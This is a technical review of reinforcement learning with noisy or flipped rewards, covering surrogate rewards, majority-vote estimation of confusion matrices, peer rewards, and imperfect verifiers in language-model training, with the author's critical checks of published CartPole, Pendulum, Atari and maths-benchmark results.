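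The cost in samples follows the same pattern. The analysis uses phased Q-learning, in which the agent can ask a simulator for a sample of any action in any state. In each of $T$ phases it draws the same number of samples for every state and action, then updates all its values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of calls of order

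$$\frac{|S||A|\,T}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\det(C)^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|\,T}{\delta}$$

Noise enters only through the factor $1/\det(C)^2$, which is 6.25 in the room. For two reward levels with equal flip rates, the factor is about 1.6 when each rate is 0.1, 6.25 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.45.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of samples needed. With many reward levels, the real number can be far lower, because the determinant can be small even when the noise is mild. For example, with 17 levels from 0 to 16, a sensor might report each level as the one below with probability 0.1, except for the lowest, which it always reports correctly. The determinant is then $0.9^{16}\approx0.19$, so the theorem's factor is about 29. But the surrogates differ from the original levels by only about 0.1, and their variance is at most 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the observed rewards.

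An agent can also mix the observed and surrogate rewards, accepting some bias to reduce the variance. In the room, an equal mix turns the two readings into +1 and −2.5. The average reward for waiting is then −0.4, which is still wrong but low enough for the agent to leave at once, and the variance falls from 6 to about 2.9. The average is negative whenever the surrogate gets more than one sixth of the weight. But choosing the weight safely requires some idea of how large the bias is.

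The method also works for continuous rewards if the designer divides their range into intervals and treats each interval as a level. Narrower intervals represent the reward more accurately but make $C$ larger, and so harder to estimate. If the error rates vary from state to state, the agent can use a separate matrix for each state. Convergence still holds if every matrix has an inverse, but the bound on the number of samples depends on the state whose matrix has the determinant closest to zero.

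### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

All of these proofs assume that the agent knows $C$. In practice it usually has to estimate the matrix without ever seeing a true reward. Wang and colleagues adapt a method for combining the answers of unreliable human labellers. It treats repeated readings for the same state and action as votes on a single true reward:

1. The agent starts with the matrix of a perfect sensor, so at first it corrects nothing.
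2. It stores the observed rewards for each state and action.
3. Once it has enough readings, it takes the most common level for each state and action as the true one, and breaks ties at random.
4. It groups together all the states and actions with the same predicted level $R_i$. The share of their readings at level $R_j$ becomes the estimate of $c_{i,j}$.
5. It inverts the estimated matrix, calculates the surrogates and uses them in its Q-learning updates. It repeats steps 2 to 5 as new readings arrive.

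Suppose the sensor in the room misread the reward for waiting only 20% of the time. After 100 waits and 100 departures, the agent has about 80 readings of −1 and 20 of +1 for waiting, and 100 readings of +1 for leaving. The majority votes are then −1 for waiting and +1 for leaving, and the estimated flip rates are $e_-=0.2$ and $e_+=0$, all correct. The surrogate reward is 1 for a reading of +1 and −1.5 for a reading of −1, so waiting averages $0.2(1)+0.8(-1.5)=-1$, its true reward.

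The procedure requires that the true reward for each state and action be deterministic and that the agent observe the true reward level more often than any other.

The original room violates the second. With $e_-=0.6$, 100 waits produce about 60 readings of +1 and 40 of −1, so the vote gives +1 for waiting, as it does for leaving. The agent therefore treats the 40 correct readings as errors, and after 100 departures it estimates $e_+$ at $40/200=0.2$. No action has a predicted level of −1, so there are no data for the other row of the matrix. If that row keeps its starting values, the surrogates are 1.5 and −1, and waiting averages $0.6\times1.5-0.4=0.5$. This is further from the true reward of −1 than the uncorrected average of 0.2.

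More data make this worse if the agent prefers waiting. As waits come to outnumber departures, the estimate of $e_+$ approaches 0.4 and the corrected reward for waiting approaches +1. The three-level example fails the same way, because a true reward of 2 is most often read as 0.

A random true reward violates the first condition. If waiting truly gives a reward of +1 on 60% of tries and −1 on the rest, a perfect sensor gives readings in the same proportions, and the agent again treats the losses as errors. If every action had this reward distribution, the correction would raise the mean reward from its true value of 0.2 to 1.

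Grouping readings from different states also assumes that those states share one matrix. An agent can estimate a separate matrix for each state, but then it has only the readings for that state's actions. If those actions all have the same true reward level, the other rows get no data. Even with a shared matrix, there may be too little data, because each state-action pair needs enough readings for a vote. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, point out that the method does not take into account that similar states and actions may have similar rewards.

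The procedure can follow error rates that change over time. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small MDP where reaching one state earns 1 and everything else earns 0, using four pairs of flip rates in turn over 70,000 steps. The agent kept only its recent readings, and its estimates adjusted after each change. Every flip rate was between 0.1 and 0.3, below one half, so the true reward was always the most common reading.

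### CartPole and Pendulum

The experiments add artificial noise to standard test problems and judge the agents by their true scores. The confusion matrix is $C=(1-\omega)I+\omega N$, where $\omega$ sets the amount of noise, $I$ is the matrix of a perfect sensor, and $N$ determines how the errors are distributed among the reward levels. With two reward levels and symmetric noise, $\omega$ is the probability that a reading is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained three policies from different random starting points for each setting, unless they state otherwise. They ran CartPole ten times for the learning curves that use an estimated $C$.

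In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 per step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed, so the best score is 200. Noise changes some of these rewards to −1, which is never the true reward. To collect enough readings for each vote, the agent groups the possible situations into 80 states. The table gives average scores for five learning algorithms. The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for good policies directly. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning, and DQN and dueling DQN are versions of Q-learning that use neural networks.

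| Noise weight | Reward used | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, known C | 165.8 | 108.9 | 173.6 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, estimated C | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, known C | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
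| 0.3 | Surrogate, estimated C | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, known C | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, estimated C | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

CartPole reverses the example of the room with the door, because here the noise adds a penalty to every step. At noise weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the mean observed reward per step is still positive, at 0.8 and 0.4. Keeping the pole up therefore remains the best policy, and correction can help only by making learning easier. At 0.3, correction multiplies the mean reward by 2.5 but the standard deviation by only about 1.4. At 0.7, the mean is −0.4, so an agent that maximizes its observed rewards should let the pole fall as soon as possible, and the uncorrected scores do collapse at this weight.

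Correction therefore helps a lot when the noise changes the best policy, but its results are mixed otherwise. At a noise rate of 0.1, it lowered dueling DQN's score with either matrix and Q-learning's score with the known matrix. Such small differences are weak evidence, because each setting had only three runs and the table gives no measure of spread. Wang and colleagues also write that DQN and dueling DQN always reach the best score of 200 with surrogate rewards, but the table shows averages from 175.3 to 200 for these two algorithms.

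The scores for an estimated $C$ at a noise level of 0.7 are hard to explain. Since 70% of readings are −1, the vote should give −1 for almost every state and action. Under the published steps, with the missing row left at its starting values, the corrected reward would average −1 per step and the agent would again learn to drop the pole. Yet Wang and colleagues report high scores, and estimated error rates close to the true ones even at 0.9. The results at 0.1 and 0.3 are better evidence for majority voting, because the true level is the most common at those noise levels.

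Another CartPole test supports the distinction between bias and variance. At a noise weight of 0.7, DQN scored 17.2 with the observed rewards and 15.6 with those rewards averaged over sequences of 100. It scored 189.3 with surrogate rewards that used an estimated $C$, and 195.9 when those surrogates were averaged.

In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it there. The reward is continuous and ranges from about −16.3 to 0, where 0 is best. Wang and colleagues divided this range into 17 intervals, and divided the situations into 16,000 states to estimate $C$. They tested DDPG and NAF, two algorithms for continuous actions. The noise could move a reward from its interval to only one other interval in the DDPG tests, but to any other in the NAF tests.

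| Noise weight | Algorithm | Observed | Surrogate, known C | Surrogate, estimated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | DDPG | −1.03 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| 0.1 | NAF | −4.48 | −0.89 | −1.13 |
| 0.3 | DDPG | −1.23 | −1.03 | −1.05 |
| 0.3 | NAF | −4.52 | −1.15 | −1.36 |
| 0.7 | DDPG | −8.76 | −1.09 | not reported |
| 0.7 | NAF | −7.35 | −2.26 | not reported |

Correction improved every reported score, and using the known matrix always worked slightly better than using the estimated one, as one would expect when the agent has to estimate a 17-by-17 matrix.

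### Atari games

The largest experiments use Atari video games and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly instead of learning a Q-table. The agents trained for 50 million steps per game, or 30 million in Pong. Rewards were 0 or 1 except in Pong, which also has −1. Wang and colleagues tested seven games and give average scores for five:

| Noise weight | Reward used | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | MsPacman | Seaquest |
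|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 1835.1 | 1239.3 | 4609.0 | 1709.1 | 849.2 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, known C | 1737.0 | 3966.8 | 7586.4 | 2547.3 | 1610.6 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, estimated C | 2844.1 | 5515.0 | 5668.8 | 2294.5 | 2333.9 |
| 0.3 | Observed | 538.2 | 919.9 | 2600.3 | 1109.6 | 408.7 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, known C | 1668.6 | 4220.1 | 4171.6 | 1470.3 | 727.8 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, estimated C | 1542.9 | 4094.3 | 2589.1 | 1591.2 | 262.4 |
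| 0.7 | Observed | 495.2 | 380.3 | 126.5 | 491.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, known C | 1805.9 | 4088.9 | 4970.4 | 1447.8 | 492.5 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, estimated C | 1618.0 | 4529.2 | 2792.1 | 1916.7 | 328.5 |

In the paper's headline result, correction with an estimated $C$ improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at a noise weight of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3. These figures compare the sums of the five scores, so games with high scores count for more. Carnival alone provides about half of the gain at 0.1 and 70% at 0.3. The scores in the table give an improvement of 82.2% at 0.1, not the stated 84.6%.

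Correction did not help everywhere. At a noise rate of 0.1, the score on Alien was about 5% lower with the known matrix than with no correction. At 0.3, the estimated matrix lowered the score on Seaquest by 36% and left the score on Phoenix about the same. The known matrix improved scores on both games at 0.3, so errors in the estimate of $C$ are the likely cause, although with three runs chance could also play a part.

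At 0.1, however, the estimated matrix gave a higher total score than the known one. Wang and colleagues also saw agents with surrogate rewards outperform agents with true rewards in some CartPole runs. They conjecture that the added noise encourages exploration, but they report no experiment that tests this.

Correction with the known confusion matrix worked about as well at a noise weight of 0.7 as at 0.3. The theory predicts this for two reward levels with equal flip rates, because the matrix determinants are −0.4 and 0.4 and the number of samples needed depends on the determinant's square. Without correction, a noise weight of 0.7 makes the average observed reward higher when the true reward is 0 than when it is 1, which is consistent with the score of 0.0 in Seaquest.

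Estimating $C$ is harder in Atari because the agent observes images and rarely sees the same one twice, which leaves too few repeated readings for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues therefore treated 32 adjacent frames as one state. They kept readings for only the latest 1,000 of these states and re-estimated the matrix every 100 steps.

This grouping breaks the condition that each state and action has a single true reward. Suppose 2 of the 32 frames truly earn 1 and the rest earn 0, with both flip rates at 0.3. About a third of the readings are 1, so the vote gives 0 for the whole group and treats both real rewards as errors. If all groups are like this one, the agent estimates $e_-$ at 0.325, close to the true 0.3, but has no data to estimate $e_+$ from.

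The faulty estimate can still be useful. With $e_+$ left at its starting value of 0, the surrogates are 1 and about −0.48. A frame whose true reward is 0 averages about −0.04, compared with 0.3 before correction, and a frame whose true reward is 1 averages about 0.56. The rewards are too small, but they are in the right order, and the correction removes nearly all of the false bonus that the agent would otherwise collect by prolonging the game. This may be why the estimated matrix often worked well in Atari even though the game states did not meet its assumptions.

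## Peer rewards, which need no estimate of the noise

Majority voting fails in the original room because the sensor misreads the reward for waiting more than half the time. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* proposes a correction that needs neither a vote nor a confusion matrix. After each action, the agent draws another observed reward at random from its experience and subtracts it from the one it has just received. Wang, Guo and colleagues call the difference a peer reward.

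### Correlated agreement

Peer rewards come from methods for scoring people's reports when nobody knows the right answers. If the score is how often two people agree, both can do well by always giving the most common answer. Correlated agreement removes this advantage by subtracting how often their answers would match if they were paired at random.

Wang, Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that imitates a faulty demonstrator. In four states the demonstrator chooses actions 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the agent has memorised all four, so it matches the demonstrator 100% of the time. If we instead draw the agent's action and the demonstrator's action from independently chosen random states, both are 1 with probability $0.75^2$ and both are 0 with probability $0.25^2$, so they match 62.5% of the time. The agent's score is the difference between the two rates, $1-0.625=0.375$. An agent that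 always chooses 1 matches the demonstrator 75% of the time with or without random pairing, so it scores 0.

The subtraction removes the credit for answers that ignore the state. The paper presents the drop from 1 to 0.375 as a punishment for memorising, but no other set of four actions scores higher here. If the agent changed one of its 1s to a 0, for example, its score would fall to 0.25.

### From agreement to rewards

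The peer reward applies the same subtraction to rewards:

$$\tilde r_{\text{peer}}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)-\xi\,\tilde r'$$

Here $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the observed reward, $\tilde r'$ is a randomly drawn reward, and $\xi$ is the peer weight, which the theory sets to 1. The draw follows a fixed rule that does not depend on the agent's current policy.

Suppose there are two reward levels, and the flip rates are the same in every state. The mean observed reward for a true reward $r$ is then

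$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=(1-e_+-e_-)\,r+e_-r_++e_+r_-$$

For $r=r_+$, this gives $(1-e_+)r_++e_+r_-$, as it should. The randomly drawn reward comes through the same faulty channel, so its mean has the same form, with $r$ replaced by $\mu$, the average true reward of the experience it comes from. At a peer weight of 1, the last two terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_{\text{peer}}]=(1-e_+-e_-)(r-\mu)$$

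The expected peer reward is the true reward times a factor, plus a constant. The factor is positive if the flip rates add up to less than 1, and the agent never needs to know those rates.

In the room, the factor is 0.4. If the agent draws equally from waiting and leaving, then $\mu=0$, so leaving has a mean peer reward of 0.4 and waiting has −0.4. Peer rewards remove the sensor's false bonus for waiting, whereas correction with the estimated matrix made it larger. They also allow the true reward to be random, which majority voting does not.

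With more than two levels, the derivation needs a confusion matrix in which the probability of falsely reporting a given level is the same whatever the true level is. The earlier three-level sensor breaks this rule because it often showed a true 2 as 0 but never showed a true 1 as 0. Its readings favour the worse action on average, and peer rewards subtract the same amount from both actions, so the agent still chooses the worse one.

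### The constant that remains

Wang, Guo and colleagues prove that Q-learning with peer rewards converges to the best policy, and that noise multiplies the bound on the number of samples by $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, as it does for surrogate rewards. Their proof relies on the claim that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They justify this claim by summing the constant over an endless sequence of steps, which adds the same total to every policy's return.

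The uncorrected reward, however, is also the true reward times the same positive factor, plus a constant. If adding a constant does not change which policy is best, ordinary Q-learning on the observed rewards finds that policy too. The convergence theorem therefore establishes no advantage for peer rewards in the problems where its proof holds.

As with the false bonus for waiting, constants do matter when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make the same point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In the room, whether the peer reward leads to the right plan depends on its weight. The totals below are for 20 steps without discounting, with equal draws from waiting and leaving:

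| Plan | True total | Mean peer total, weight 1 | Mean peer total, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Wait 19 times, then leave | −18 | −7.2 | 2.4 |
| Wait all 20 steps | −20 | −8 | 1.6 |

At a weight of 0.2, the agent subtracts 0.12 on average from a waiting reward that averages 0.2. Waiting still gives a small positive reward on average at each step, so the agent waits. It leaves at once only if the weight is above one third. If 95% of the agent's experience comes from waiting, the rewards it draws are lower, so the weight has to be above five sixths.

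A weight of 1 works here because the true rewards for leaving and waiting have opposite signs. Suppose instead that waiting gives a reward of −1 per step, leaving gives −3 once, and the sensor is perfect. The agent should leave at once, for a total of −3, since waiting all 20 steps gives −20. The average of the two rewards is −2, so the mean peer reward is −1 for leaving and +1 for waiting. An agent maximizing peer rewards therefore waits all 20 steps.

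The opposite error is also possible. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains that lowering rewards in episodic tasks encourages agents to finish as fast as possible, which helps in the original room but would hurt in a task where the agent should keep going.

When rewards are discounted, a standard method lets the agent add a constant $c$ without changing its preferences. On the step that ends the episode, the agent adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$, as if the constant continued forever. This doesn't fix the peer reward, because an agent that compensates this way for everything it subtracted has the same preferences as under the uncorrected reward, which includes the false bonus. To exclude the bonus, the agent would have to know how much of the subtracted average came from noise, which requires the flip rates.

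### CartPole and Pendulum

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested peer rewards in CartPole with a peer weight of 0.2 and noise that flipped rewards between +1 and −1 at equal rates in both directions. They trained DQN and dueling DQN for 10,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The table shows the average score per episode at the end of training, out of a maximum of 200, and the spread across runs.

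| Algorithm | Flip rate | True reward | Observed | Surrogate | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 0.1 | 195.6 ± 3.1 | 185.2 ± 15.6 | 183.9 ± 10.4 | 198.5 ± 2.3 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.2 | 195.6 ± 3.1 | 168.8 ± 13.6 | 165.1 ± 18.2 | 195.5 ± 9.1 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.3 | 195.6 ± 3.1 | 177.1 ± 11.2 | 192.2 ± 10.9 | 174.1 ± 32.5 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.4 | 195.2 ± 3.0 | 185.5 ± 10.9 | 179.2 ± 6.6 | 191.8 ± 8.5 |
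| DQN | 0.1 | 183.6 ± 7.6 | 189.3 ± 12.7 | 188.3 ± 8.2 | 177.2 ± 19.1 |
| DQN | 0.2 | 184.0 ± 7.3 | 189.7 ± 7.9 | 192.7 ± 9.2 | 170.0 ± 24.8 |
| DQN | 0.3 | 184.0 ± 7.3 | 183.2 ± 9.8 | 185.4 ± 15.9 | 190.5 ± 14.3 |
| DQN | 0.4 | 184.0 ± 7.3 | 169.7 ± 18.6 | 184.8 ± 16.4 | 183.1 ± 13.3 |

The paper's main text reports only the dueling DQN results and describes the peer reward's scores as consistently higher. But at a flip rate of 0.3, the peer reward's average of 174.1 is well below the surrogate's 192.2 and slightly below the uncorrected reward's 177.1. The peer reward does even worse with DQN. Those results are in the appendix, and they show it with the lowest average of the four at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

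The evidence for faster learning is stronger. An agent that keeps the pole up for longer completes fewer episodes in 10,000 steps. With both algorithms and at every flip rate, agents completed fewer episodes with peer rewards than with observed or surrogate rewards. At a flip rate of 0.4, for example, dueling DQN completed 106.9 episodes with peer rewards, 125.8 with surrogate rewards and 163.1 with observed rewards.

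The experiments follow the CartPole set-up of Wang and colleagues, in which flip rates below one half leave the best policy unchanged. They therefore do not test whether peer rewards can correct a wrong policy, as peer rewards with a weight of 1 do in the room.

CartPole also shows why the theoretical weight can be a poor choice in practice. Every true reward is +1, so $\mu=1$, and at a weight of 1 the mean peer reward is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent would have no reason to keep the pole up. At a weight of 0.2 and a flip rate of $e$, the mean is $0.8(1-2e)$, which is positive for every rate in the table.

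Wang, Guo and colleagues found that weights between 0.1 and 0.4 worked reasonably well in CartPole, although 0.4 made later training less stable when there was little noise. Lowering the weight gradually from 0.4 to 0.1 helped. In their imitation experiments on the Atari game Freeway, the average score was 22.5 at a weight of 0.2 but 8.9 at a weight of 1.

For Pendulum, the paper shows learning curves but no table of scores. The reward range is again divided into 17 intervals, and the noise is uniform. With the peer correction, DDPG learned the best policy at the noise levels tested, while agents trained on the observed rewards did worse, especially when the noise was heavy. Since all Pendulum episodes have the same length, a constant left over in the rewards can't change the best policy.

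### Less bias, broken ties or more exploration

The random draw adds variance to the reward, so lower variance cannot explain the advantage over uncorrected rewards. In the room, with a weight of 1 and equal draws, the variance of the reward for waiting rises from 0.96 to 1.6, while the mean difference between leaving and waiting stays at 0.8. The agent therefore needs about two thirds more readings to estimate the reward for waiting equally well. Subtracting the average observed reward instead of a random one would give the same mean without the extra variance.

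Wang, Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The first is that peer rewards contain less bias. As the sum of the flip rates approaches 1, the constant in the observed reward can become very large relative to the shrunken true reward, whereas the constant in the peer reward stays moderate. For example, with reward levels of 0 and 1 and flip rates of 0.4, the observed reward has a mean of $0.2(r+2)$ and the peer reward has a mean of $0.2(r-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is at most 1. A large constant can make it harder for a neural network to learn the small differences that matter.

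This explanation is plausible for Pendulum. If 70% of readings were wrong and every wrong interval were equally likely, the mean observed reward would be about $0.26r-5.95$, so true rewards from −16 to 0 would have observed averages from about −10 to −6. It does not explain CartPole, because with reward levels of +1 and −1 and equal flip rates, the constant term in the mean observed reward is zero.

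The other explanation is that random subtraction breaks ties. When rewards take only a few values, two states can easily have the same average reading, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either. In one of the paper's tests, the rewards of two states come from normal distributions with means of 0.6 and 0.4, cut off at 0 and 1. With two readings from each state, observed rewards favor the better state in 54.6% of trials, the worse one in 39.8%, and neither in 5.6%. Peer rewards reduce ties to 0.3%, but they raise both correct answers, to 58.0%, and wrong ones, to 41.7%.

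The appendix repeats the test with other kinds of noise. The broken ties split almost evenly between correct and wrong answers, with slightly more wrong ones in four of the five other cases that produced ties. This is expected, because a reward drawn at random carries no information about which of the two states is better. Breaking ties can therefore help only indirectly, for example by making the agent try more actions early in training, as Wang, Guo and colleagues also suggest.

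Exploration might also increase because the subtraction lowers the average reward. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that lowering every reward by a constant has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates. Actions the agent has tried then look worse than untried ones, so it explores more. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, this made Q-learning much faster. This paper, too, assumes that the constant doesn't change the best policy, an assumption that Müller and Kudenko correct for tasks with episodes.

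In CartPole, this effect would be modest. At a flip rate of 0.1 and a peer weight of 0.2, the subtraction lowers the mean reward from 0.8 to 0.64. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is equivalent to raising the starting estimates by 16, while the observed value of keeping the pole up indefinitely is 80. Estimates that start near zero would still be too low, but by a smaller margin.

Peer rewards seem to do more than remove noise. At a flip rate of 0.1, dueling DQN used 86.2 episodes with peer rewards and 101.2 with true rewards, and a method that only removed noise should not beat noise-free rewards. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that peer rewards may also have a more convenient scale, or that CartPole's true reward may itself be imperfect. The paper does not report a run that subtracted a fixed amount from every reward, which would help distinguish these explanations because it would lower the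 average without breaking ties.

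## Imperfect verifiers in the training of language models

The flipped-reward problem also arises when a program marks a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a maths question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier may be rules that compare the final answer with a reference, tests run on the model's code, or another language model. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

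A verifier makes a false negative when it rejects a correct answer, for example because the model wrote 12/36 and the reference is 1/3, and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In maths, rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. Language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

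### Backward and forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a channel with two fixed flip rates. The false-positive rate is $e_-$, the false-negative rate is $e_+$, and the two must add up to less than 1. For an observed reward $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1, their backward correction is the same as the surrogate reward:

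$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

With $e_-=0.1$ and $e_+=0.3$, an accepted answer gets a reward of $0.9/0.6=1.5$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.6\approx-0.17$. A correct answer averages $0.7(1.5)+0.3(-0.17)=1$ and a wrong one averages $0.1(1.5)+0.9(-0.17)=0$, matching the true rewards.

The forward correction changes the update instead of the reward. A policy-gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to a weight, which in the simplest case is the reward. The forward correction uses a weight of $e_+$ for accepted answers and $e_+-1$ for rejected ones, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The weights then average 0 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as with true rewards, and in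 the example it is 0.6 times the size. The method needs only the false-negative rate, and it avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

The uncorrected reward has the same property, however. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, $1-e_+$, and subtracting a constant from every answer's weight does not change the average policy gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant matters in practice because training uses small batches, limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

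### What scaling within a group does

Many systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ answers, the weight of answer $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{\tilde r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of four. The observed rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.5 and −0.17 have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which give the same advantages. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any correction that multiplies the observed reward by a positive number and adds a constant. Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the standard deviation. Their backward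 correction subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, and their forward correction subtracts nothing.

The noise itself does not cancel completely. A correct answer has a mean observed reward of $1-e_+$ and a wrong one has $e_-$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to $1-e_+-e_-$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive for large groups:

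$$\frac{1-e_+-e_-}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts. With the same flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the gap falls from 2 to about 1.2 on a prompt the model answers correctly half the time, and from 4.6 to 1.8 on one it answers correctly only 5% of the time, so hard prompts lose more of their signal. Uniform flips weaken the signal but reverse it only if the two rates sum to more than 1.

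Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with artificially flipped rewards. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | One minus both rates | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
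| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of the third column predicts whether the model improves. The theory also predicts that noise affects only how fast the model improves, not its final accuracy, but the runs were too short to check this. The prediction about final accuracy applies only when training includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that noise lowers final accuracy.

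When the false positive and false negative rates added up to the same total, false positives did more harm. Rad and colleagues link this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas predict faster late learning without false negatives, and the run without them did worse. The gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers explains the result better. For a prompt the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the gaps are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, because with only false negatives many groups contain no accepted answer and give no signal.

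### Estimating the error rate and testing the corrections

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model, TinyV, recheck a random 10% of rejected answers. If the rules accept 600 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the 40 rejections it rechecks, then an estimated 100 of the 400 rejected answers are false negatives, and the estimated rate is $100/(100+600)\approx0.14$. A moving average smooths the estimate as the model being trained changes. The method assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. If TinyV wrongly accepts some answers, the estimate is too high.

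They trained four models on maths problems with real verifiers and tested them on six maths benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Appeals" means that the judge's second opinion replaces the reward for the rechecked answers.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Judge only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
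| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rules. Training on the judge's rewards alone produced the worst trained model every time, and left Llama worse than before training. The forward correction scored slightly lower than the rules on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

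These gains may not come from correcting the noise, because the corrected runs also drop GRPO's usual scaling. Subtracting the other answers' average reward already removes the constant offset that the noise adds to every reward, so the backward correction only multiplies every weight by the same number, which depends on the error rates. A run with uncorrected rewards, scaled the same way as the corrected runs, would show how much the correction contributes.

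In tests with artificial noise, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, both corrections performed nearly as well as training on true rewards. The forward correction worked about equally well for assumed false-negative rates from 0.1 to 0.3, as expected if the rate only changes a constant. The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high, which makes its multiplier too large.

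In another test, the false-positive rate was 0.2 and the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without correction, and 31.9% after training with the forward correction. Uncorrected noise also cut Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the forward correction kept it at 74.2%. A weaker signal alone should slow learning rather than leave a model worse than it started, so something else probably harmed the uncorrected runs.

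### How much noise training tolerates

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much noise matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a prompt came up, they flipped the test results of its whole group of answers with a fixed probability. At flip rates up to 20%, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The confidence intervals allow larger losses. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Scores fell substantially at 40%.

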